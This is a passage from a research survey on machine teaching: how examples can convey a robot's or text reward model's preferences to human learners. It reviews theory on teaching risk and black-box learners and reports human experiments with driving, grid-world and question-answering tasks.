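Since demonstrations can't reduce the teaching risk, Haug and colleagues have the teacher add features to the learner's worldview. In each round, their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner imitates the teacher's demonstrations again using the larger set of features. In the text example, it would add tone, then formatting. Adding a feature might mean giving a robot an extra sensor or telling a person that a quantity they have neglected matters a lot.

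The teacher has to choose from a fixed list of teachable features. Otherwise it could teach the reward itself as a single feature and bring the risk to zero in one step. Haug and colleagues suggest that for people the list might contain only simple combinations of things they can observe.

The experiments tested TRGREEDY on 100 random grids, each with 400 cells grouped into 100 blocks and one feature per block. The teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. Learners did significantly better with TRGREEDY than with features taught in random order. Another method, which simulated the learner's progress after every possible choice and took the best, did slightly better but was very slow and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. In smaller grids with a few rewarding blocks and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually began with a feature of one of these, as a sensible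 human teacher would.

In other trials, Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldviews and no extra features. Performance varied less between learners as the teaching risk fell, but many learners with a fairly high risk also did well. This was more common when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner could then do well by knowing where a single good block was. A high teaching risk means that a learner may fail badly, but it gives little information about how often that will happen.

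All these learners were programs that learned each new feature instantly and perfectly, and the teacher knew the true weights and the learner's worldview. An auditor of a text reward model knows the weights, but they apply to thousands of unnamed numbers in the hidden state, and the auditor has no matrix for the reader's worldview. For a reader who follows five properties, each corresponding to one direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the teaching risk would be about 0.999 if those directions were unrelated to the weights. The true figure is probably lower, because people's preferences shaped the reward model and people presumably prefer things they can notice.

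*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea in the opposite direction, with a robot that learns from a person. Features that the person consistently optimises vary little between demonstrations, while features that the person neglects vary widely. The robot finds the neglected features, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered the person's reward significantly better than a robot that asked at random. But the robot can only compute how much a feature varies if it already measures that feature, so the method can't discover one that nobody has thought of.

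### A learner the teacher can't see into

An auditor usually doesn't know which features a reader has. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher in this position in *Teaching a black-box learner*. The learner chooses from a set of rules and always adopts one that fits every example so far. The teacher doesn't know the learner's features or its set of rules, only that the set contains the correct rule. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a teacher who can't interact with the learner can do no better than random examples, but one who can interact gets close to the best possible set of examples.

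The first half uses a small example of six chatbot answers, each rated on three qualities. The reward model accepts the answers rated (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and rejects three others with the same ratings negated. Each reader looks at only one quality and tries to find the cut-off between accepted and rejected answers. A reader who looks at the first quality needs only (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3), because their first ratings are the closest to zero on either side.

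A reader who attends to the third quality needs (2, 3, 1) and its negative instead. If the teacher leaves out (2, 3, 1), every approved answer this reader sees has a 3 on the third quality. The reader may then put the cut-off at 1.5 and wrongly reject the missing answer. The same argument applies to each of the six answers, so a teacher who doesn't know which quality the reader attends to has to show them all. With k qualities, that teacher must show 2k examples, although any one reader needs only 2.

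If the pool is a random sample from a larger set, having to show all of it is the same as teaching with random examples. *Teaching a black-box learner* gives a second construction where all the learners share features but consider different odd exceptions to the rule, and the teacher again has to show everything. These are worst cases, built so that no answer is equally informative to two readers. Real readers' features overlap, and an auditor who knows something about the overlap could do better than choosing examples at random.

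For the second half, the teacher quizzes the learner. Every wrong rule makes a mistake on at least one item in the pool, so a complete teaching set must include at least one mistake of every wrong rule. The teacher can't list the wrong rules in advance, but it meets them one at a time, whenever the learner adopts one and gets quiz questions wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each of the m items in the pool a weight of 1/m and a random threshold.
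2. Quiz the learner on the whole pool and note its mistakes.
3. While the mistakes' total weight is below 1, double the weight of each. If an item's weight passes its threshold, show it as an example.
4. Let the learner adopt a new rule that fits all the examples, and repeat until it makes no mistakes.

Items that the learner keeps getting wrong are the most likely to become examples. To see why there are not too many, let t be the size of the best teaching set. Each round of doubling doubles at least one item in that set, because the set contains a mistake of every wrong rule. An item's weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2m) times, and there can be at most t × log₂(2m) rounds of doubling. Each round adds at most 1 to the total weight, and the expected number of examples is at most proportional to the final total:

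expected examples ≤ (1 + t log₂(2m)) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

N is the number of rules the learner might hold, and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

For a pool of 1,000 pairs, 1,000 possible rules and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 227 examples if the best set has 2. If the best set has 10, it gives 1,096, which is more than the pool contains. The guarantee may therefore be useless for a pool small enough for a person to read. In trials with programs, though, the algorithm did far better than the guarantee. In one trial with 4,000 points in two moon-shaped clusters, 19 examples brought the learner to within 0.01 of the accuracy it would have reached with all 4,000. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the algorithm chose 4,445.

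The quizzes are a bigger obstacle for human readers. Before every new batch of examples, the reader would have to predict the outcome for every item in the pool, and *Teaching a black-box learner* says the algorithm is better suited to machines. This burden can't be avoided in general, because if a learner might believe in an exception for one particular item, the teacher can rule that out only by asking about the item or showing it. In a variant that needs only one pass through the pool, the learner answers "don't know" whenever the rules it still considers disagree, and the teacher then shows the correct answer. A program can determine exactly when those rules disagree, but a person can hardly be expected to.

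The theory also requires the learner's set to contain the correct rule. A reader who has never noticed tone has no rule that involves tone, so the quizzes would keep revealing mistakes that no example could correct. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to such learners by having the teacher aim only for the best approximation the learner can express. The paper also proves better bounds for learners that are less adversarial than the worst case, such as one that prefers new rules close to its current one.

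A person who reads a reward model's examples generally lacks some of the needed features, and the teacher doesn't know which ones. Neither line of theory fully covers this case. Haug and colleagues allow for missing features but assume the teacher knows which ones are missing. Dasgupta and colleagues study a teacher who doesn't know the learner's features, but they assume the learner has all the features it needs.

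### Translated features and slightly wrong ones

The teacher can do better if the learner's features are just a different encoding of the teacher's. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) considers a teacher and learner with different feature spaces and an unknown one-to-one mapping between them. The teacher gives the learner exams to estimate the learner's current state, then picks examples that speed up learning. If the learner reports a numerical score for each question, the teacher can estimate that state by solving linear equations.

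People who read comparison pairs are harder to examine because they typically give only a binary answer, which response they expect to win, about pairs from a fixed pool. The guarantees don't cover that combination. Assuming a one-to-one mapping between the teacher's features and the learner's also excludes readers who overlook tone. Two answers that differ only in tone have different features for the teacher but identical features for such a reader, so no mapping from the reader's features can recover the difference.

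Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, asked how wrong a teacher can be about the learner and still succeed without quizzing the learner. Their learner keeps a score for each candidate rule and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever the rule contradicts an example. At η = 1, the learner eliminates contradicted rules. It then acts on a rule drawn at random, with probability proportional to its score.

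Mistakes about the learner's starting beliefs are fairly harmless. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is within 50% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most three times the error the teacher was aiming for. Mistakes about the learning rate, η, can make the teaching fail. Suppose the teacher assumes η is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. After three examples that contradict a wrong rule, the teacher calculates that the rule's score has fallen to 0.001 of its starting value. The score is really 0.125 of that value, so the teacher stops too soon. Devidze and colleagues found that an error of any size in η can, in some tasks, leave the learner wrong at least half the time. They propose checking the learner's real progress before stopping, which an auditor could do with a few test pairs.

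For errors about features, the guarantee comes with several conditions. The teacher's version of each item's features must lie within some distance of the learner's, a small shift in features must change only a few of any rule's answers, and η must be below 1. Some rule must also fit all the data perfectly in the teacher's version. In a simulation with 160 images of moths and butterflies, 67 equally likely rules and an η of 0.5, the bound on the learner's error works out as

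(ε + 67 × δ) × 2^s

where ε is the error the teacher aims for, δ is the largest mistake it makes about any rule's error rate, and s is the number of answers that the shift in features may change. If δ is a single percentage point, the bound is already at least 0.67, which is no better than guessing. The simulated teacher held up much better than that when Devidze and colleagues added random noise to its features.

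However, a missing feature is different from a noisy one. Dropping tone from an answer's description shifts the answer's features by its entire value for tone, and this shift is largest for the answers where tone matters most.

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) measured how much mismatched features harm human learning. Their 480 participants saw a grid of either plain points or stick-figure dinosaurs and had to label every item after a program revealed one labelled example per class. The program chose its examples using its own arrangement of the grid, which could differ from the participant's. Participants did about as well with a program that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8 as with an error-free program that had an alignment of 0.3. The pattern was less clear when each class filled a column of the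 grid. The program assumed that participants would give each item the label of the nearest example, but in this case many did not, and some laid out tile patterns instead.

### Learners who pick up new features

Nearly all of this theory holds the learner's features fixed unless the teacher adds one. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that real students adapt their representations over time, and psychologists have observed this. *Categorization in the Wild* (2019) reviews experiments in which people who had practised sorting line drawings spotted the defining features faster than people who hadn't, and practice at sorting faces made people more sensitive to the features that mattered for the task. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), participants learned categories and rewards from natural images, and worked out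 which dimension mattered even though they saw each image only once.

*Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025) describes earlier experiments with textures, in which only the people who learned the categories came to see the textures differently. Others showed no change after the same number of training trials. The same examples can evidently teach some learners a new feature but not others.

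*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a learner who acquires new concepts. Each concept has prerequisites, and a lesson about a concept is indistinguishable from noise until the learner has them. For instance, a reader can't learn that a reward model penalises needless caveats before noticing caveats. If the target concept is three steps away, two lessons bring no benefit, but a third can be enough to reach it. Progress therefore comes in a jump, whereas teaching risk falls gradually as the teacher adds features. Taşkesen also proved that giving all learners the same sequence of lessons can be slower than teaching them individually, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types of learner. An auditor who prints a single set of examples for everybody risks that slowdown. But Taşkesen's model fixes the order of concepts in advance for each learner, and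 it doesn't cover a person who happens to notice a feature because two examples look odd side by side.

Such discoveries would also undermine the selection methods. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for greedy selection assumes that a person starts with a fixed set of candidates and that each example can only remove some of them. A reader who begins to notice tone halfway through adds new candidates. Tone might then explain pairs that accuracy had seemed to explain, and the remaining examples may be poor choices for the reader's new view.

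For a program whose only feature is accuracy, the pair of equally accurate answers whose scores differ by 0.6 yields the equation 0 = 0.6, which no weight can satisfy. A person might reread both answers and notice that one sounds more confident, but might also focus on an accidental difference, such as a longer opening sentence. These theorems don't give the probability of either outcome.

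## Experiments with people who watch robots

Nearly all the learners in these theorems were programs, but roboticists have also tried selected examples on people, in conditions that suit the selection methods well. The reward was linear and usually had three to five features, and participants were told the features or could see them on a screen. Careful selection still helped people much less than it helped programs, and the benefit depended on things the theory leaves out, such as whether the examples showed both sides of a choice.

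### Eight ways to drive

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. They varied the other car's lane, distance and speed, and told the robot car either to merge right or to drive on. The 21,216 situations fall into four kinds. If the other car is in the right lane and the robot has to merge there, it can go ahead or behind. If the other car is in front, the robot can stay behind it or pass. If the other car is close behind, the robot can change lanes or speed up. In the fourth kind, the cars never get in each other's way. Huang and colleagues distinguished two driving strategies in each kind, for a total of eight.

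Their exact learner model is the eliminating observer. The approximate models are more forgiving. They compare the path the car took with the path it would have taken under the candidate weights, and measure the gap in one of three ways:

- the reward lost, as in the gentler likelihood described earlier;
- the average distance between the two paths on the road;
- whether the two paths follow the same strategy.

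A model can then drop every candidate whose gap exceeds a threshold, or keep them all and make those with larger gaps less probable. The two rules are equivalent under the third measure, so there are five approximate models. The second measure suits a passenger who can't calculate rewards but can see that two manoeuvres look alike.

With the exact model, selection stopped after one example. Every other set of weights that Huang and colleagues had sampled would have produced at least slightly different driving in that situation, so a program that detects any difference could identify the true weights at once. The approximate models needed more examples. Huang and colleagues chose thresholds that made several examples useful, because they expected people to be teachable but inexact. They didn't fit the thresholds to data from people.

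The study recruited 191 people online for six groups, one for each learner model. It excluded 30 who couldn't name the car's two possible goals, leaving 161, or about 27 per group. After watching the examples, each participant saw six new situations with four possible paths in each, picked the path that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

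The best of the five approximate models measured the distance between paths and dropped candidates beyond a threshold. Its examples taught people better than the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). If the two had taught equally well, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in 2.5% of experiments, which is below the usual 5% cutoff for significance. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, although they also showed more examples. Across the groups, the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

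Huang and colleagues then recruited 33 more people, kept 28 of them, and showed them the car's driving in eight random situations. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, they generated 1,000 random sets and used the one with median informativeness. The best approximate model's examples did better than these random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The exact model's single example seemed to do worse than the random ones.

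### Seeing only one side of a choice

Huang and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that people did well on strategies they had seen in an example and worst when they had seen only the opposite strategy. People who had watched the car merge behind but never ahead tended to expect it always to merge behind, and they predicted its merges less well than people who had seen no merges.

None of the learner models predicts this. In all of them, the true weights fit every example perfectly, so an accurate example can't weaken the learner's belief in those weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first guess which strategy the car will follow and then think about the details, or may copy what they have seen without inferring any reward.

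To measure the pattern, Huang and colleagues scored how many helpful examples each group had seen for each strategy. The score was the number of times the group had seen the strategy or, if it never had, minus the number of times it had seen the opposite strategy. The score correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83), but they devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data, which tends to inflate correlations.

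They therefore added *coverage* to the selection method. Once further examples would barely strengthen the modelled learner's belief in the true weights, the method takes each strategy it hasn't yet shown and adds the most informative available example of it. In a third round they recruited 63 people and kept 53. Some saw examples from the best approximate model with coverage added, and the others saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies.

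| Examples | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate model | Exact model | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model | Random examples | 0.23 |
| Random examples with coverage | Random examples | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | Random examples | 0.049 |

Only the combination of model and coverage beat random examples significantly, and it barely did so (p = 0.049). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for the number of tests. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With three comparisons against random examples, the threshold becomes 0.017, and the result is no longer significant. The win over the exact model has a similar weakness, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models using the same scores they then tested. They report p = 0.07 for the overall effect of coverage, but the test statistic beside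 it corresponds to about 0.18, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The coverage finding is therefore promising but not established. Applying it to text would take little effort. An auditor who shows a pair in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher would also show one in which it scores the shorter answer higher, if such a pair exists. But coverage requires a list of things to cover. Huang and colleagues could sort every traffic situation by where the other car was and how the robot responded, while nobody has a complete list of the ways one chatbot answer can be better than another.

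### Informative examples are hard to read

Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a series of experiments with simpler robots that move around small grids. In the first two, reported in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 162 people learned three games. Each game had three features: taking a step, which was penalized, and two others, such as entering mud and delivering a package. Tutorials explained which events earned rewards or penalties, but not how much each one counted. Participants watched the robot's best routes and then had to produce the best route on six new maps.

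The researchers replaced mud, packages and other objects with plain coloured shapes so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. This allows a clean test of learning from examples, but people who read chatbot answers already have many opinions about what makes an answer good.

In the first experiment, 54 people saw SCOT's examples, which carry the most information for a learner that works by elimination, or an equal number of less informative ones. Participants found the best route in 61% of tests after SCOT's examples, 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30), and 18 people per group may be too few to detect a modest benefit. But SCOT showed no sign of the large advantage it has when the learner is a program. Participants also tended to rate SCOT's examples as the least informative.

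One likely reason is that SCOT prefers examples that few weight vectors could have produced. These rule out the most for a learner that works by elimination, but people also find the behaviour in them hardest to predict. The researchers graded the difficulty of their tests by how few weight vectors could have produced the behaviour. Over both experiments, participants found the best route in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

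The second experiment tested the team's expectation that people would do better if the examples started easy and grew harder. The 108 participants saw five examples per game, which went from easy to hard, went from hard to easy, or were all hard. The order made no difference overall (p = 0.98). On hard tests, people who had seen only hard examples did better than those whose examples went from easy to hard (46% correct against 34%, p = 0.05).

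That may be because some of them were copying. Hard examples resemble hard tests, so a person who memorises routes and looks for a similar map would benefit from hard examples without thinking about rewards. One participant said the effort went into memorising the pattern of each level and matching the robot's movements to it. But most of the comments that the researchers could classify sounded more like weighing trade-offs, especially from people who had seen five examples instead of two or three. The researchers point out that they may have encouraged this by telling everyone in the tutorials that the score was a weighted mix of particular events.

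Clearer maps helped participants more than pacing did. In the second experiment, half the participants saw maps with little clutter, each as similar as possible to the one before, so a single new patch of mud might be the only visible reason for a new route. The other half saw cluttered maps that had little in common. On hard tests, people who saw the clearer maps got 45% right, compared with 31% for the others (p < 0.001), though there was no reliable difference on easier tests. Even so, people rated the clearer maps as more puzzling and more work. An auditor could imitate these maps by editing one property of a response and leaving the rest alone, but an edit to a text often changes other properties too, whereas adding a patch of mud to a map changes nothing else.

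### Working out what the learner expects

An example can be useful because it contradicts what the learner believes. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. After seeing the two-step detour described earlier, a viewer knows that mud is at least twice as bad as a step, but may think that the robot always avoids it, however long the detour. When a second patch stretches the detour to four steps, this viewer expects another detour, but the robot drives through the mud. That choice shows that mud is at most four times as bad as a step.

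SCOT does not take the viewer's expectations into account. It compares the robot's route with alternatives that start with one different step and then continue in the best possible way, and few people would think of those. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with the routes that a viewer might actually expect. Their algorithm has three steps:

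1. Draw a sample of the weight vectors that the viewer might still believe in.
2. For each available demonstration, work out which route the viewer would expect under each of these vectors.
3. Show the demonstration that would rule out the most of what the viewer might believe, update the estimate of the viewer's beliefs, and repeat until no demonstration adds anything.

They tested it on 216 people and kept 212, again using three games with three features each. This time they told participants what the features were. Everyone saw five or seven demonstrations per game. Each group's demonstrations carried the same total information for a learner that works by elimination, so any difference between the groups would have to come from how people took the information in.

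Modelling the viewer's expectations raised the share of correct answers on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Overall, viewers did about equally well with or without the new method. It also took them more mental effort, and they replayed its demonstrations slightly more often. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations differed too much from what viewers expected.

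The loss on easy tests came from only one of the two groups that saw the new method's examples. The experiment also tested whether it helps to introduce features gradually, for example by starting with the trade-off between mud and steps and adding recharging stations later. With the new method, people scored 91% on easy tests when features were introduced gradually and 75% when they were not. For the second group, Lee and colleagues chose somewhat less informative demonstrations in two of the three games to keep the number of demonstrations equal. The loss may therefore have more to do with that choice than with modelling expectations.

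Gradual introduction had no significant effect overall (p = 0.18). Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for anyone to need it. That is plausible, but it also means the experiment couldn't show whether the technique would help with the dozens of properties that may affect a text's score.

### Testing people along the way

All these methods choose their examples in advance, so the teacher has to guess what the learner has understood. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) had the teacher check this by asking the learner questions. Dasgupta and colleagues' teacher has to quiz the learner on the whole pool, but here a few questions per game were enough because the teacher already knew the learner's three features.

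The teacher keeps a large collection of candidate weight vectors, each scored by how strongly the learner seems to believe in it. A demonstration produces inequalities, as before. Candidates that satisfy an inequality keep their scores relative to one another, while those that violate it lose more the further they are from satisfying it. If the learner then gets a test wrong, the teacher compares the wrong answer with the right one and adjusts the collection to fit the mistake. If an answer conflicts badly with the whole collection, the teacher resets the collection. A model that eliminates candidates can't handle a learner who misses something a demonstration should have taught, because it has already removed the candidates that the learner still believes in.

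Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed 204, divided equally among three groups:

- One group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance.
- A second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they got it wrong.
- The third group also got an extra demonstration aimed at each mistake, followed by further tests until they answered correctly.

Every group had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests in the delivery game and 22 in a harder game with a skateboard, where the value of fetching the board depends on how far away it is and how far the robot has to travel afterwards. The researchers then measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a participant's route earns than the best route.

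| Group | Average regret, both games | Skateboard game only |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 | not significantly different from the others |
| With tests, corrections and extra teaching | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full method cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), the clearest success in the series. Most of the reduction came from the harder game. In the delivery game, average regret works out to about 0.15 with the full method and 0.22 with demonstrations alone.

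It is less clear which part of the method produced the gain. The second and third groups both practised the task they would later face, and the second group did not differ significantly from either of the others. No group got the same amount of practice with extra demonstrations picked at random, so the gain may be due as much to practice as to the choice of examples. An auditor could easily provide similar practice by asking readers to predict which of two responses will score higher and then telling them the answer.

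The participants didn't notice the benefit. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41). In the skateboard game, people who got tests and corrections without extra teaching found their lessons less usable than people who only watched did, and several asked for more demonstrations. So if an auditor asks readers whether a set of examples was helpful, their answers may have little to do with how much they learned. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) concludes that the best teaching method probably depends on the task.

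In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reused the same lessons and added a technique from mathematics classrooms, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. For each test, Narayan found the most common mistake among Lee's earlier participants, such as assuming that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps. One group had to explain what was wrong with a route based on that mistake and then give the right one. A second group explained their own answers, and a third gave answers without explaining them.

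Of the 39 participants, 30 returned a day or so later for a second test. Neither technique had a significant effect on either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test, while the third got slightly worse. This difference was well within chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), though Narayan's abstract presents it as better retention. With 8 to 12 people left in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

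The written explanations are more useful, because they show how people reasoned. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and trade-offs, as the selection methods assume, and they did better than most of the others. Only two mainly copied earlier routes. Narayan notes that reasoning about rewards may improve performance, or that people who are good at the task may tend to reason that way. Either way, these people had a short list of events that they knew could matter. A reader of chatbot answers also has to work out what could matter, and none of these experiments tested that.

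### Telling people the reward

Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that even when designers tell people a robot's weights, it can be hard to predict from them what the robot will do, particularly if there are many features or the features are hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. They cite earlier evidence that people understand a robot better when they see demonstrations along with the weights.

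Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT compared many ways of explaining a reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), had given one reason for doing so, which is that people can better teach a robot what they want if they can see what it has got wrong. In the 2022 study, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher *workload*, the mental effort a task demands, as the number of features grew. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, although complete or nearly complete information came with a higher workload. The next best approach was *abstraction*, which groups related features. It supported understanding better than the remaining methods and reduced workload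 when there were many features.

Even for robots, selecting examples may therefore work less well than showing people the weights directly, if the features have names. Showing the weights is hardly an option for a text reward model, because they apply to unnamed numbers. Abstraction is more promising, if someone can find groups that make sense to readers. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports a wider series of these experiments, which also varied the number of robots and the number of tasks a person had to do at once. Abstractions again balanced understanding and workload well, but they had to suit the task and the user.

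### The price of detail

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) asked whether a computer could find good abstractions and predict how hard they would be to use. They described each abstraction by its *complexity* and *distortion*. Complexity is the information, in bits, that a group label gives about the original item. Distortion is the average squared error of the best guess at an item's reward from its group label.

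If four squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1 are all in one group, the best guess for each is the average, 0. The complexity is 0 bits and the distortion is (1 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 1)/4 = 0.82. Splitting them into a group of two good squares and a group of two bad ones raises the complexity to 1 bit. The best guesses become 0.9 and −0.9, each off by 0.1, so the distortion falls to 0.01. If each group instead contains one good square and the bad one with the opposite reward, the reader has to keep track of two groups, but the best guess for both is still 0. The complexity is then 1 bit and the distortion is still 0.82.

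The *information bottleneck* is a mathematical method for finding groupings with the least distortion for a given complexity. The researchers applied it to a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In one version the rewards fell smoothly with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a map divided by colour into one to eight regions, ranked a set of features by importance and then drew the best path across the grid. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers grouped the squares on some maps by something irrelevant, such as their column. They analysed data from 45 of the 51 participants.

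In a second experiment, with 47 people, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. Participants saw a chart of colours grouped by reward, then had to collect the most valuable coloured samples on a separate grid.

| Task and reward | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and best path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
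| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The numbers are rank correlations, so −1 would mean that every increase in distortion went with a worse result. More distorted maps led to worse rankings in all four cases. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the two rewards and accounted for differences between individuals.

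The near-perfect correlation in the smooth grid probably reflects what the maps contained more than how people think, since nobody can tell which of two squares is worth more if the map gives them the same colour. The drop between the grid and the colour task is more informative about people. On the grid, the colours were on the squares participants had to cross. In the colour task, participants had to look up each sample on a separate chart before planning a path. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step helps explain the weaker results, and they also point out that some people found the best path by luck. Readers of text always face the extra step, since they must decide whether an answer is, say, overconfident before they can apply a rule about overconfidence.

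In these experiments people also received a simplified form of the reward itself, so they did not have to infer it from behaviour. The software that made the groups had to look up the reward for every possible input, which is easy with 25 squares. Sanneman and colleagues expect faster approximate methods to handle larger tasks, and mention large language models as a possible application. For a text reward model, a program could easily group responses with similar scores, but the same group might contain a brilliant short answer and a mediocre long one, and the reader would still need a description of what they had in common.

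## Experiments with people who read text examples

Participants in the robot studies were given a list of what might matter, but readers of text rarely get one. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested whether people without such a list could learn from nine examples when to trust an AI that answers questions about written passages.

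### Nine lessons about an unreliable AI

The passages came from Wikipedia, and each question required facts from two articles. The researchers deleted one supporting sentence from each passage so that leaving the question to the AI would sometimes be the better choice. For each test question, participants could answer it themselves or press a button to hand it to the AI. Participants who had been through the teaching couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding.

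The selection method needs no named features because its learner model assumes that people judge a new passage by its similarity to passages they have already seen. Each example teaches the reader either to rely on the AI or not to, and has a radius that sets how similar a new passage must be for the lesson to apply. If a new passage falls within the radius of several examples, the model takes a vote among them, weighted by similarity. If it falls within none, the reader falls back on their initial belief about the AI. Suppose a passage is within range of two examples, with a similarity of 0.9 to one that taught "don't rely on it" and 0.6 to one that taught "rely on it". The first gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the vote, so the modelled reader answers without the AI.

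The method measures similarity with *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This relaxes the robot methods' first assumption, that teacher and reader share a list of features, but the two do have to agree on which texts are alike.

A greedy algorithm then builds the set of examples. At each step it tries every remaining passage with every possible radius, and adds the combination that most reduces the modelled reader's mistakes. If the same lesson is right for all passages within each radius, the greedy set has the familiar guarantee of achieving at least 63% of the best possible reduction for its size.

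The researchers first looked for weak spots in a real question-answering model but found only a few small ones, so they built a simulated AI. They grouped the passages by their embeddings into 11 topics, such as plants, soccer and politics, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. The correct lesson was always that the AI is good, or bad, at a particular topic.

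Each of the nine examples had four stages:

1. The participant answered the question or left it to the AI.
2. The participant saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. The screen showed two contrasting passages, one just inside the example's radius and one just outside it, along with ten words typical of the region.
4. The participant wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

These rules stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions.

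This group and two others had 50 people each. The second group got 18 examples chosen with LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. They answered nine and read the other nine, but saw no contrasting passages or typical words. The third group got no teaching but could see the AI's answer to every test question before deciding whether to use it.

In the taught group, 25 of the 50 people wrote the right lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). Another 14 people in the taught group wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question instead of the topic. One concluded that the AI was bad at comparing the release dates of media, when it was bad at everything to do with movies. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

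The test scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught, right lessons | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, wrong lessons | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| Untaught, AI's answers visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

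Taught participants did about as well overall as untaught ones. This result isn't quite a failure for the teaching, because the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. That difference also makes it impossible to measure the effect of the teaching alone. The comparison with LIME doesn't isolate the effect of example selection either, because the taught group also had the contrasting passages and the typical words.

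People who wrote the right lessons scored 9 points higher than those who wrote the wrong ones (p = 0.01). Most of that gap comes from the questions they answered themselves. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because careful readers may both write better lessons and give better answers.

More troubling, the last column shows that people who had worked out the right lessons, and could read them on the screen, barely used them to decide when to press the button. The AI was right on 7 of each participant's 15 questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would score about 47 on those questions. People with the right lessons scored 53, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If they had always followed their lessons, they would have scored close to 100 on the nine topics the examples covered. An auditor who only asks readers to state what a reward model prefers would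 miss this problem, so auditors should ask for predictions too.

The conditions also favoured the method. Topic is among the easiest properties of a passage to notice, and the artificial AI's errors followed groups that came from embeddings. A reward model's tendency to score confident answers highly could apply equally to plants and soccer. An embedding that mostly tracks topic may place an overconfident answer about plants far from one about soccer, and the method would then treat them as examples of different behaviours.

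### What the teacher has to know

Before recruiting people, Mozannar and colleagues tried the method on simulated readers who learned exactly as the model assumes. In one test, the simulated reader was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often. They withheld facts about the reader from the teacher, or made the reader's learning less exact, and measured how far the reader's accuracy after 30 examples fell below the best achievable.

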